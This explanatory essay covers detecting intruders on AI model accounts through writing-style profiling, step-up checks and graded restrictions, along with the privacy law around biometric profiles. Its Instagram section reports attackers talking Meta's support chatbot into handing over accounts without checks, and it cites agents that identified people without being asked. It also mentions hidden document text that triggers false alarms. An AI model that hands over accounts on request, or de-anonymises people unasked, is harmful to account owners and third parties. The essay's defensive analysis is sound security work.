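Some false alarms are arguably acceptable because an owner can pass a brief check in seconds but can't make a thief forget what they have read. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32 percent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in such findings, but the result is consistent with the large share of health conversations that Zaman and Hoque found.

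Whether the trade is worthwhile depends heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose each one takes 30 seconds of an owner's time. The daily style check that flagged 381,000 out of a million owners would take up about 3,200 hours every day, or around 570 hours for each intruder it caught, and few thefts would justify that. The running score that flagged about 100 owners a day would take 50 minutes in total, which is very little even if it caught only one thief.

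False alarms can still be distributed unfairly among owners, even when the total is low. At 100 false alarms a day, the average owner would see one about every 27 years. But if half of them fell on the 1 percent of owners whose writing varied most, those owners would each face a check about every 200 days, compared with about every 54 years for everyone else. Real prompts are not independent, so the most variable owners could be flagged much more often.

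Owners who write in distress are more likely to be flagged if their behavior changes, but their conversations may also contain what they would least want a thief or a partner to read. A quick identity check that doesn't accuse them of anything might still be in their interest, as long as they can pass it from wherever they are.

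## What to do when an intruder is suspected

Account owners will set off most alarms, so a provider can't lock the account each time. Freeman and colleagues note that some legitimate users can't or won't pass an extra identity check, and recommend challenging or blocking only the most suspicious logins. With an assistant account, the provider can also take a smaller step by restricting access to stored memory or a single action while the conversation continues.

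### Matching the response to the suspicion

A response makes sense if the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes innocent owners. If p is the probability that an intruder is speaking, B is the harm the response would prevent and C is its cost to an owner, the provider should act when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In terms of odds, p / (1 − p) has to be greater than C / B.

A step-up check is an extra proof of identity that the provider demands only when something looks suspicious. It takes half a minute if the owner's phone is within reach. But Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, found that only 47.8 percent of Google logins that triggered a check succeeded in the same session, although some of the failures were probably hijackers. If half of wrongly suspected owners lose four hours and the rest lose almost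 nothing, the average loss is two hours. If stopping an intruder is worth 20 hours to the owner, the check is worthwhile only when the odds of an intruder exceed 2 to 20, a probability of about 9 percent.

The next table arranges six responses by their usual cost to the owner. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly suspected owner | Probability of an intruder at which to use it |
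|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Nothing they would notice | Any |
| Notify the owner through another channel | A message to read | 0.05% |
| Withhold personal memories | Less relevant answers | 0.5% |
| Hold risky actions | A delay, if they need one of those actions | 1% |
| Demand a step-up check | Half a minute, or hours without their phone | 9% |
| End all sessions | A new login on every device and interrupted work | 50% |

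A notice should reach the owner somewhere the intruder is unlikely to control. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for US government systems that would also suit an assistant. The operator must support at least two contact addresses per user. After an event such as an account recovery, the operator normally alerts every address except postal ones and explains what to do if the user didn't cause it.

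Withholding memories works only if the provider blocks every way of reaching them. If the assistant stops mentioning the owner's illness but the memory page and old chats stay open, the intruder can read about it there. The provider can leave harmless preferences in place, such as short answers. It should also show that personal memory is off, so that an owner who takes blood thinners, for example, knows the assistant isn't taking that into account.

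Some actions, such as changing the recovery email, may warrant confirmation at any level of suspicion. As suspicion rises, the provider can hold more actions, including exports, searches of old chats and access to connected apps.

Temoshok and colleagues recommend responding to signs of fraud during a session by making the user authenticate again, ending the session or alerting support staff. They also say that failing to disable a compromised login method usually does more harm than disabling a sound one by mistake. This is a reason to act quickly when a token turns up in stolen data, but it applies poorly to weak suspicions, where nearly everyone the provider locks out would be the account's owner.

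### How well step-up checks work

Doerfler and colleagues examined the checks that Google showed to suspected hijackers between February and May 2018. Bots made 300,000 of the attempts, and people using phished passwords made about 51,000. Another 453 were part of targeted attacks on 214 accounts. For comparison, the last column gives the results for ordinary users logging in from an unfamiliar device and network.

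| Check | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Ordinary users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email | 100% | 92% | – | 5% |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | Too few | 66% |
| Name the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | Too few | 65% |
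| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | – | 77% |
| Answer a security question | – | 93% | – | 48% |

Giving up or switching to another check counts as a stopped attempt for a hijacker and as a failure for a legitimate user. The rows also describe different accounts, because Google asked for the strongest proof it expected each owner to be able to give. Someone with a phone on file would never have been asked about login location.

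Phone prompts stopped more phishers than text messages did. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because a prompt shows the device and location of whoever is trying to log in, while a text message contains only a code. A notice from an assistant provider should include the same details.

Attackers have since learned to get around prompts by sending one after another until the owner approves one to make them stop. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current US guidelines, therefore doesn't accept a prompt that the owner can approve without copying a code between devices. A passkey is safer still against phishing because it uses a secret key on the owner's device that works only with the provider's real website. Hardware security keys, which work on the same principle, stopped every attack in the Google data, but the sample was tiny and included only two targeted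 attacks.

None of these figures covers the typical thief of an assistant account, who has a copied session token and perhaps the rest of the browser's data. An emailed code would be a bad choice against this thief, because the malware that copied the token may also have stolen the owner's email session. NIST bars email as a second channel for logging in, though it allows emailed codes for account recovery. A partner who knows the phone's PIN could pass most of the checks in the table.

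Passing a check is also weak evidence of who will be typing an hour later. Google's system didn't challenge phishers again once they had got into an account. An assistant provider would do better to repeat the check before the most sensitive actions, and to accept an earlier check only for the device that passed it.

Within a week, 97.3 percent of Google users who faced a login check had reached their account, slightly more than the 95.8 percent for logins with only a password. But a week is a long time to wait for an assistant that someone uses for work. In a study of 65 people by Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (*Verify It's You*), participants found checks that appear only when a login looks risky more usable than comparable two-factor logins. This supports asking users to verify themselves only rarely, although the sample was small.

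### One conversation, step by step

The owner of the account in the earlier calculation lives in Seattle, and an intruder with a copied token opens the account on a new computer in Denver. With the ratios used there, the probability of an intruder is now 0.09 percent. The provider records the device and address, and sends a notice describing both to the owner's phone. If the owner reports that it wasn't them, the provider can skip the remaining steps and end the sessions. If the owner is the one in Denver and confirms this with a passkey, the provider does nothing more.

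Suppose the owner is asleep and doesn't see the notice. The intruder asks for a plumber near "my house in Denver", which raises the probability of an intruder to 1.8 percent. The assistant lists some plumbers, since that does no harm. But the provider withholds the owner's personal memories and blocks exports and searches of old chats. It tells the user on screen that these features will return once they confirm their identity.

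After ten prompts in an unfamiliar style, the probability that an intruder is using the account reaches 15 percent, and the provider asks for an extra identity check. The intruder can't pass it, so they keep chatting but can't use the restricted features.

A failed check is weaker evidence than it seems. In the Google data, phishers passed 4 percent of checks by text message, while 59.3 percent of logins with a phone-based or similar device check succeeded in the same session. If those rates applied here, failing would have a likelihood ratio of

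0.96 / 0.407 ≈ 2.4

and the probability would rise from 15 to only about 29 percent, because so many owners fail too. Passing would lower it to about 1 percent.

The intruder then searches the old chats for "password". The provider has already blocked the search, but the attempt has a ratio of 10 and raises the probability of an intruder to about 80 percent. The provider ends every session and requires a passkey or another strong proof at the next login, since the intruder may also have the password. About one time in five, this locks out the owner, who needs a way back in that doesn't depend on a single device. The record from the first step helps with repairs because it shows which chats the intruder opened and which memories date from that session.

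A thief who opened the memory page within seconds of arriving would defeat this sequence. To stop that, the provider would have to require a check before showing the page on any new device, whatever the score. A partner at the owner's desk might never trigger the first step. Requiring a fingerprint for the memory page on every device would help, though it would slightly inconvenience the owner each time.

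### Why the assistant should not quiz the speaker

An assistant with a memory could instead ask something that only the owner should know, such as the name of the owner's sister. But the intruder may have already read the answer on the memory page or be able to find it in an old chat. The question can also reveal private information. An intruder who is asked "Which medicine did you start taking in March?" learns that the owner started a medicine in March, and would learn even more if the assistant offered several answers to choose from.

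Owners may do worse than thieves on a quiz about the assistant's stored memories, because many owners have never read them. If an entry is wrong, an owner who answers truthfully would fail, while an intruder who had just read it would pass.

The 93 percent success rate of security questions in the Google data is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Phishers who tried to answer got them wrong 78 percent of the time because they didn't have the answers, but victims often couldn't remember the answers either. A question about an assistant's memory is more like the one about the last login location, which stopped only 10 percent of phishers, who could get the answer from their victims.

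The provider could ask about something that isn't in the chats, such as when the owner created the account. This stopped 91 percent of phishers, but only 13 percent of users recovering a Google account passed it.

NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, which accompanies the previous edition of the guidelines, explains that NIST withdrew security questions partly because the answers are often "private but not secret". Facts about the owner's life that a partner knows fit that description. NIST also points out that people answer approximately, for example with "Central High" instead of "Central High School". A language model could recognize both as correct, but the more inexact answers it accepts, the easier it is for an intruder to guess one.

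The current edition forbids systems from prompting people to use such questions when choosing a password. Its summary of the secrets used to prove identity includes passwords, one-time codes and recovery codes, but not remembered personal facts.

### The Instagram takeovers

A chatbot with the power to hand over accounts can be used to steal them, as happened with Meta's AI support assistant in 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that on May 31, instructions began to spread on Telegram for making the assistant add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account during a password reset. That weekend, pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* lists the cosmetics retailer Sephora as another victim.

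Most details of the method come from people who claimed to have used it, but Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* reports that Meta acknowledged and fixed the flaw. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, takeovers reportedly continued for a day after Meta announced the fix.

The Next Web also reports that the assistant changed the addresses without verifying anyone's identity. If so, the attackers didn't need to impersonate anyone convincingly, and a model better at spotting liars would have been only a partial fix. The software that changes an email address should first require the user to pass a check outside the chat, whatever the model has concluded.

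An assistant that has withheld memories because it suspects a change of speaker should not restore them just because the user gives a good explanation, since an intruder could give one too. Evidence from the conversation can justify restricting an account, but only a separate check should lift the restrictions.

### What the model can do by itself

Without help from the provider, a model can decline to repeat a sensitive memory, ask for confirmation before it sends an email, or explain how to secure an account. It can't verify a passkey or end a session unless the provider has given it a tool for that.

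Rules about whose instructions a model should follow don't establish who is typing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, sets out a chain of command that ranks instructions by source, such as OpenAI, a developer or a user. An intruder's messages arrive as user messages, so they carry the same authority as the owner's. The document's goals include empowering users and preventing serious harm to "users or others", and it acknowledges that its goals can conflict. On a stolen account, the model may harm the owner by helping the intruder.

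A model that suspects an intruder could say so. This is the most candid choice, and it lets an owner clear up a misunderstanding or correct an outdated memory. But it also warns an intruder, who can then invent an explanation, such as a recent move, and it may hurt an owner who is in distress. The wording also matters, because "My notes say you live in Seattle" discloses a fact about the owner, while "some of this doesn't match your saved details" discloses much less and doesn't accuse anyone.

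The model could also become more careful without mentioning it, for instance by giving general answers and leaving out personal facts. An intruder might not notice, and the model would avoid accusing an innocent owner. But the owner would get worse answers without knowing why, and would have no reason to prove their identity so that the model could use its memory of them again. If the owner asked whether anything had changed, the model would have to admit it or lie.

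In a third design, the model sends the provider a signal, which the provider can weigh alongside the device, the login and the account's history. Suppose the model signals in 20 percent of intruders' conversations and 1 percent of owners'. If the odds that an intruder is present start at 1 to 111,000, one signal raises them to about 1 to 5,600. Under the scheme above, those odds justify only recording the event, which is a good reason not to let the model lock accounts by itself.

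The objection to signaling is that the assistant would be reporting on its user. Owners should know about this in advance, and the signal could be limited to a category such as "conflicting home city", without any text from the conversation. Someone could also abuse signals by hiding text in a document that makes the model raise an alarm when the owner pastes it in, so a signal alone should never lock the owner out.

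The three designs can work together. The model can flag a possible change of speaker, the provider can decide what to restrict, and the screen can show which features are off and how to get them back. The owner then knows what has changed, and the provider doesn't have to reveal which clue led to the restrictions, so an intruder learns only that there is a check to pass.

### Memories that open only for the right face

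Bio-Memory, the system described in *Personalizing LLM Agent Memory Using Biometrics*, makes the identity check part of every memory search. It stores a list of numbers representing the owner's face or palm with each memory. When someone asks a question, the system compares a new image of that person with the stored numbers, and a memory becomes available only if

cos(b, bᵢ) ≥ τ

where b represents the person asking, bᵢ is the record attached to memory i and τ is the threshold. The system then searches the available memories for the ten most relevant. If none match the person, the assistant answers without any personal memory.

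The researchers tested this by merging ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a memory benchmark, into one shared store. They gave each conversation an identity from a public collection of face or palm images, then asked questions about it once as the owner and once as another of the ten people. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched those of the correct answers. Across seven face collections and ten sets of palm images, answers to owners averaged between 26 and 31, and answers to other people averaged between 4 and 7.

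The difference shows that the filter withheld most of the useful memories from the wrong person. The researchers report no results for the same system without the filter, so the difference doesn't support their suggestion that it has no downside for owners. They used only a tenth of the benchmark's questions. The faces and palms did not belong to the people in the conversations, and nobody tried to fool the system with a photograph, though a thief who has the owner's name can often find a picture of the owner online.

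The approach would still use faces to distinguish the owner from a partner who sits down at the owner's unlocked laptop. Most of the other responses can't do this, because the device and address match the owner's. If the system also tagged new memories with the speaker's face, the partner's facts would stay out of the owner's profile.

The owner would then need a working camera whenever the assistant used a personal memory, and the provider would have to store biometric data, which has its own legal status. Old chats would need the same protection, or the partner could read them without asking the assistant. When the system fails to recognize an owner, perhaps in a dark room, the owner loses access to the memories for that question but can keep using the assistant.

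## The privacy cost of profiling every owner

A provider can't know in advance whose account an intruder will take over, so a style check needs a record of how every owner writes. Google measured nine hijackings a day per million accounts. At that rate, intruders would take over about 0.33 percent of accounts in a year, so the provider would profile roughly 300 owners for each one it might help.

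The provider already holds the chats, which contain far more about the owner than a profile does, and it could calculate a profile from them at any time. Storing the profile mostly adds speed, because a program can compare a text with millions of profiles much faster than it can reread millions of chat histories. The profile may also outlast the chats if the provider doesn't delete it when the owner deletes them.

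### Linking separate accounts

Suppose an owner has a work account under their real name and a second account under an invented name for questions about divorce. The provider might already link the accounts if the owner uses both on the same device, but comparing style profiles could link them even across separate devices. PromptAnonBench showed that a provider can recognize some people even when they send prompts through an anonymizing service.

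In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models link accounts on ordinary websites. Their program first uses a model to extract details such as jobs, interests and writing habits from a person's posts. It converts these details to embeddings, retrieves the most similar candidates and asks a model to choose the best match or none. It then rates its confidence in the match so that it can discard doubtful ones.

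In one test, Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and the program tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to them. When 99 percent of its matches had to be correct, it found 45.1 percent of the right accounts among about 89,000 candidates. An older method without language models found 0.1 percent. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two sets with a year's gap between them, and the program matched about a third of the users at the same precision.

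Both tests probably overstate the risk to someone trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, and every person in these tests had a match among the candidates. Most assistant users probably have no secret second account, so a provider that searched for such accounts would get more false matches.

People who write more are easier to identify. In a test that used only film discussions, the program matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten. An assistant account can contain hundreds of messages on many subjects. Its stored memory already summarizes the kind of details that Lermen and colleagues had to extract.

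In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could work out a person's name. They gave an agent with web access 40 search histories from a 2006 AOL release, chosen for their repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent found 10 identities that the researchers could confirm. From 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and email addresses masked, it found only one, by combining the person's affiliation, research topic, publications and career dates. Those conversations came from at most 12 people, so the result isn't a success rate of 1 in 30 people.

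Agents also identified people when nobody had asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten invented records each, with one person in common, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77 percent of tests and GPT-5 in 13 percent. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7 and 0 percent. The small tables made the task easy, but a provider that uses an agent to investigate alarms about a change of speaker would need a similar instruction, because the agent might otherwise also identify the owner's roommate.

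### Traits the owner never mentioned

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied what a model can infer from 1,057 donated ChatGPT histories. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a Llama model to guess users' traits from the rest. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For at least half of the users whose country or gender the model reliably got right, it needed only the first 5 percent of the history.

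The score for country is less surprising than it looks, because the filter did not target place names, so a question about buses in Lagos could have stayed in, and Portuguese made Brazilians easy to recognize. For 212 Indian users, the model also guessed religion and voting preference, with scores of 0.71 and 0.52 respectively.

Wrong guesses can also do harm. The model misclassified nearly half of the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. If a provider used such guesses to decide whether the speaker had changed, it could mistake a woman who asked about Linux for a man using her account.

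Models can also infer some mental states. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text. Personality seems harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared models' judgments with questionnaires from 555 interviews and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited.

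These studies used text, so they don't show that anyone could recover the same traits from a numerical profile. An average of ten style measures probably reveals little, but an average of embeddings that capture meaning could reveal more because it reflects what the owner talks about.

The record of alarms may reveal more about an owner than the profile itself. People phrase requests for emotional support differently from other requests, so a log of when an owner's writing seemed unusual could also show when they were in distress. A provider that kept every running score for years would hold a rough history of the owner's crises, even if it never tried to infer anyone's mental health.

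### Advertisers, courts and thieves

A provider might build a style profile for security and later use it for other purposes. An advertiser could use it to recognize the same person on two accounts or to guess an age group. There is no evidence that any assistant provider uses style profiles this way, but other chatbot data already reaches advertising companies. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, entered "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded where their websites sent data. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent readable text from the conversation to a Microsoft service that records how people use websites.

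Courts can demand data too. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company could have to produce users' sensitive conversations in a lawsuit. If the provider kept a style profile of every owner, investigators could also ask it which owner most likely wrote an anonymous letter. The provider could try to answer from the chats alone, but ready-made profiles would make such searches easy enough to do routinely. The answer could easily be wrong, since the best match among millions of owners may be someone else who writes like the letter's author.

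Someone who stole the profiles could use them to recognize the owners elsewhere. They could also imitate an owner by privately testing thousands of versions of a message against the profile and sending only the closest match. Owners can't change their writing habits as easily as they can change a stolen password.

### When writing style counts as biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats chats and profiles as personal data, so a provider needs a legal basis to use them. Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh it. Under Recital 49, part of the explanatory text before the articles, network and information security is a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The recital gives preventing unauthorized access as an example, so a provider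 has a good case for using this basis for a takeover check.

That basis is not enough if the profile is biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using it to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company's legitimate interest in security is not an exception.

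A stored chat is not biometric data under this definition, because nobody has processed it to recognize the writer. A style profile is harder to classify. The provider creates it by technical processing of the owner's behavior to confirm who is typing, and Patel and colleagues describe prompting style as a "behavioral biometric". But a check with an equal error rate of 38.1 percent hardly confirms anyone's unique identity. If that argument succeeds, improving the check would eventually bring the profile under stricter rules.

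Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract. A half-minute identity check probably doesn't have such an effect. Locking someone out of an account they need for work might, so a provider would be wise to offer a quick review by a person.

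The EU's AI Act regulates verification less strictly than identification. Its list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Even if writing style counts as biometric, a check against only the owner's profile should therefore fall outside that category. Searching every profile to identify the intruder might fall within it, even though the search could use the same stored data.

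Two American state laws are clearer about some of this. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires consent for identifiers such as fingerprints and face scans, but it excludes writing samples and information derived from them. Even if a court decided that "writing samples" meant only handwriting, the law's list of identifiers does not include writing style. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers behavioral characteristics that a business uses to establish identity. Its examples include keystroke patterns and rhythms, which describe how someone presses the keys, not which words they choose. But the list of examples is open-ended, so a court could decide that the law also covers a style profile.

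The next table shows whether each law treats the data as biometric.

| Law | Stored chat | Numerical style profile | Keystroke timing used to recognize someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Disputed | Yes, if it can identify the person |
| EU AI Act | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Illinois | No | No | No |
| California | No | Disputed | Yes |

### What the EU may change

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the digital omnibus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus Regulation (EU 2025/0360)*. The EU adopted the package's AI rules in June 2026, but the GDPR changes were still a proposal in late November. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on October 21. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its position, according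 to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

The most relevant proposal is a new exception to Article 9 for biometric verification. The Commission seems to think Article 9 covers verification as well as identification, since the exception would otherwise be unnecessary. Society for Computers and Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that two EU data protection bodies welcomed an exception when the verification tools stay under the individual's sole control. A style profile on the provider's servers would not meet that condition, but one on the owner's laptop might.

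France objected that the change would let any organization introduce biometrics "simply because the technology is available", according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council's text adds safeguards to the exception.

The Council also wants to clarify when data stored under a code instead of a name is still personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for one organization but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The provider's style profiles would remain personal data because the provider knows whose they are. If it gave numbered profiles to an outside security company, that company might not have to follow the GDPR. The Council says the definition of personal data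 is unchanged, but the campaign group noyb disputes this and says user IDs and similar codes would often fall outside the law, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

According to noyb, the Council's text would also presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. This would make a style check easier to justify under Article 6. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft had dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22, which covers automated decisions.

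### Storing less about each owner

A provider can reduce the privacy cost by changing what it stores, where and for how long. It can combine the options below, each of which affects detection differently.

| Design | What the provider stores beyond the chats | What detection loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare full texts on demand | Only the result | Intruders who trigger no other signal |
| Keep a numerical profile | A list of numbers for every owner | Some detail from the original messages |
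| Keep the profile on the owner's device | Only the result | Intruders on other devices |
| Delete the profile's data after a short period | Recent data only | Owners who write rarely and intruders who stay |
| Profile only owners who opt in | Profiles of volunteers | Everyone else's account |

With **comparison on demand**, the provider compares new messages with old ones only after another signal, such as an unfamiliar login, and then discards the calculation. It can use the slower methods that read the text itself because it checks fewer accounts. This design can't keep a running score for every account, so it would miss a partner using the owner's laptop or a thief whose copied session token raises no suspicion.

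A numerical profile lets the provider check constantly with little computation. But an average can hide the differences between an owner's work and home styles, and numbers from an old embedding model can't be compared with those from a new one. After changing models, the provider would have to recalculate every profile from the chats, and couldn't do so for chats the owner had deleted.

Storing the profile on the owner's device keeps it from the provider's advertisers and from anyone who breaks into the provider's servers. It could help detect a partner using the owner's computer, whom address and device checks miss. It would not catch a thief who copies the session token to another computer, because the profile isn't there. That computer could also send the provider a false result. An owner with a phone and a laptop would need two profiles or a secure way to copy one between them.

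The industry association Eurosmart (2026) describes another option for storing biometric data in general, in which no single organization can control the data or read it unencrypted. This might let an owner use one profile on several devices without giving the provider a readable copy. But an identity check on each new device would be simpler, and it would work before the owner had typed anything.

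Keeping messages for only a short time may reduce accuracy very little for people who write often, because recognition in PromptAnonBench became less reliable as the known conversations got older. But someone who opens the assistant twice a month might never have enough recent prompts for the check. Short retention also helps a patient intruder. If the provider keeps 30 days of messages and the owner stays away for 30 days, only the intruder's messages remain, and the check will flag the owner when they return.

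If a style profile counts as biometric data, opt-in profiling fits the GDPR best because owners can give explicit consent. But if only 5 percent of owners enroll and their accounts are no more likely than others to be hijacked, the check covers at most 5 percent of takeovers. The provider must also require an identity check before anyone can turn profiling off, or an intruder will turn it off before doing anything else.

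Temporary chats are a problem for every design. An owner who opens one expects the assistant not to remember it. If the provider checks the chat's writing style anyway, it uses private messages for a purpose the owner may not expect. If it doesn't, an intruder can avoid the check by using temporary chats.

### Privacy lost to an unnoticed intruder

The strongest reason to accept a profile is that an undetected intruder also invades the owner's privacy. A stranger can read years of conversations about illness, money and relationships, and a partner can keep reading new ones for months. An owner might reasonably prefer a profile, stored as a list of numbers on the provider's servers, to either of these. The GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security, so a provider can't treat doing nothing as neutral.

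How much privacy a style profile protects depends on what it adds to other defenses. Let t be the share of accounts that intruders take over in a year, and d the share of those takeovers in which the profile prevents harm that nothing else would. B is the average harm prevented, e is the share of profiles that someone steals or misuses in a year, and H is the resulting harm to each owner. Keeping the profiles is worthwhile if

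t × d × B > e × H

Google's old figure gives a t of about 0.0033. Suppose, for illustration, that the profile makes the difference in 5 percent of takeovers and that one breach every 20 years exposes every profile, so d and e are both 0.05. For profiling to prevent more harm than it causes, an exposed profile then has to do less than about 1/300 of the harm of a takeover. This may be true for most people, since the numbers in a profile reveal much less than their chats. For a whistleblower with an anonymous account, an exposed profile could be worse than a takeover.

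The value of d is probably low, because some intruders only read. If PromptPrint's results apply, one who types could send about 51 prompts before the running score raised an alarm. The profile helps most against an intruder who would otherwise use the account unnoticed for weeks, because even late detection protects every conversation the owner has afterward.

### Protection without a writing profile

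A passkey prevents many takeovers without recording how anyone writes. When the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, the phone checks the fingerprint itself and sends the provider only a cryptographic proof. If the provider no longer accepts passwords, a thief can't log in with a stolen one. If the provider also requires the passkey before it shows old chats or the memory page, a thief with a copied session token can't read them. Device-bound sessions would make most copied tokens useless.

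Profiling is also harder to justify legally if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the GDPR, a provider that relies on legitimate interest has to show that the processing is necessary. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU data protection bodies want the proposed biometric exception to state that organizations should use less intrusive verification where reasonable.

However, a passkey can't show who is typing after the owner has unlocked the account. Asking for a fingerprint again before sensitive actions would stop a partner whose fingerprint isn't registered on the device, as long as the phone doesn't accept a PIN instead.

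An owner worried about a partner could add a style profile kept only on the laptop. But the alert would have to go to a device or email account that the partner can't open. Otherwise, the partner could dismiss it and would also learn that the owner had been checking.
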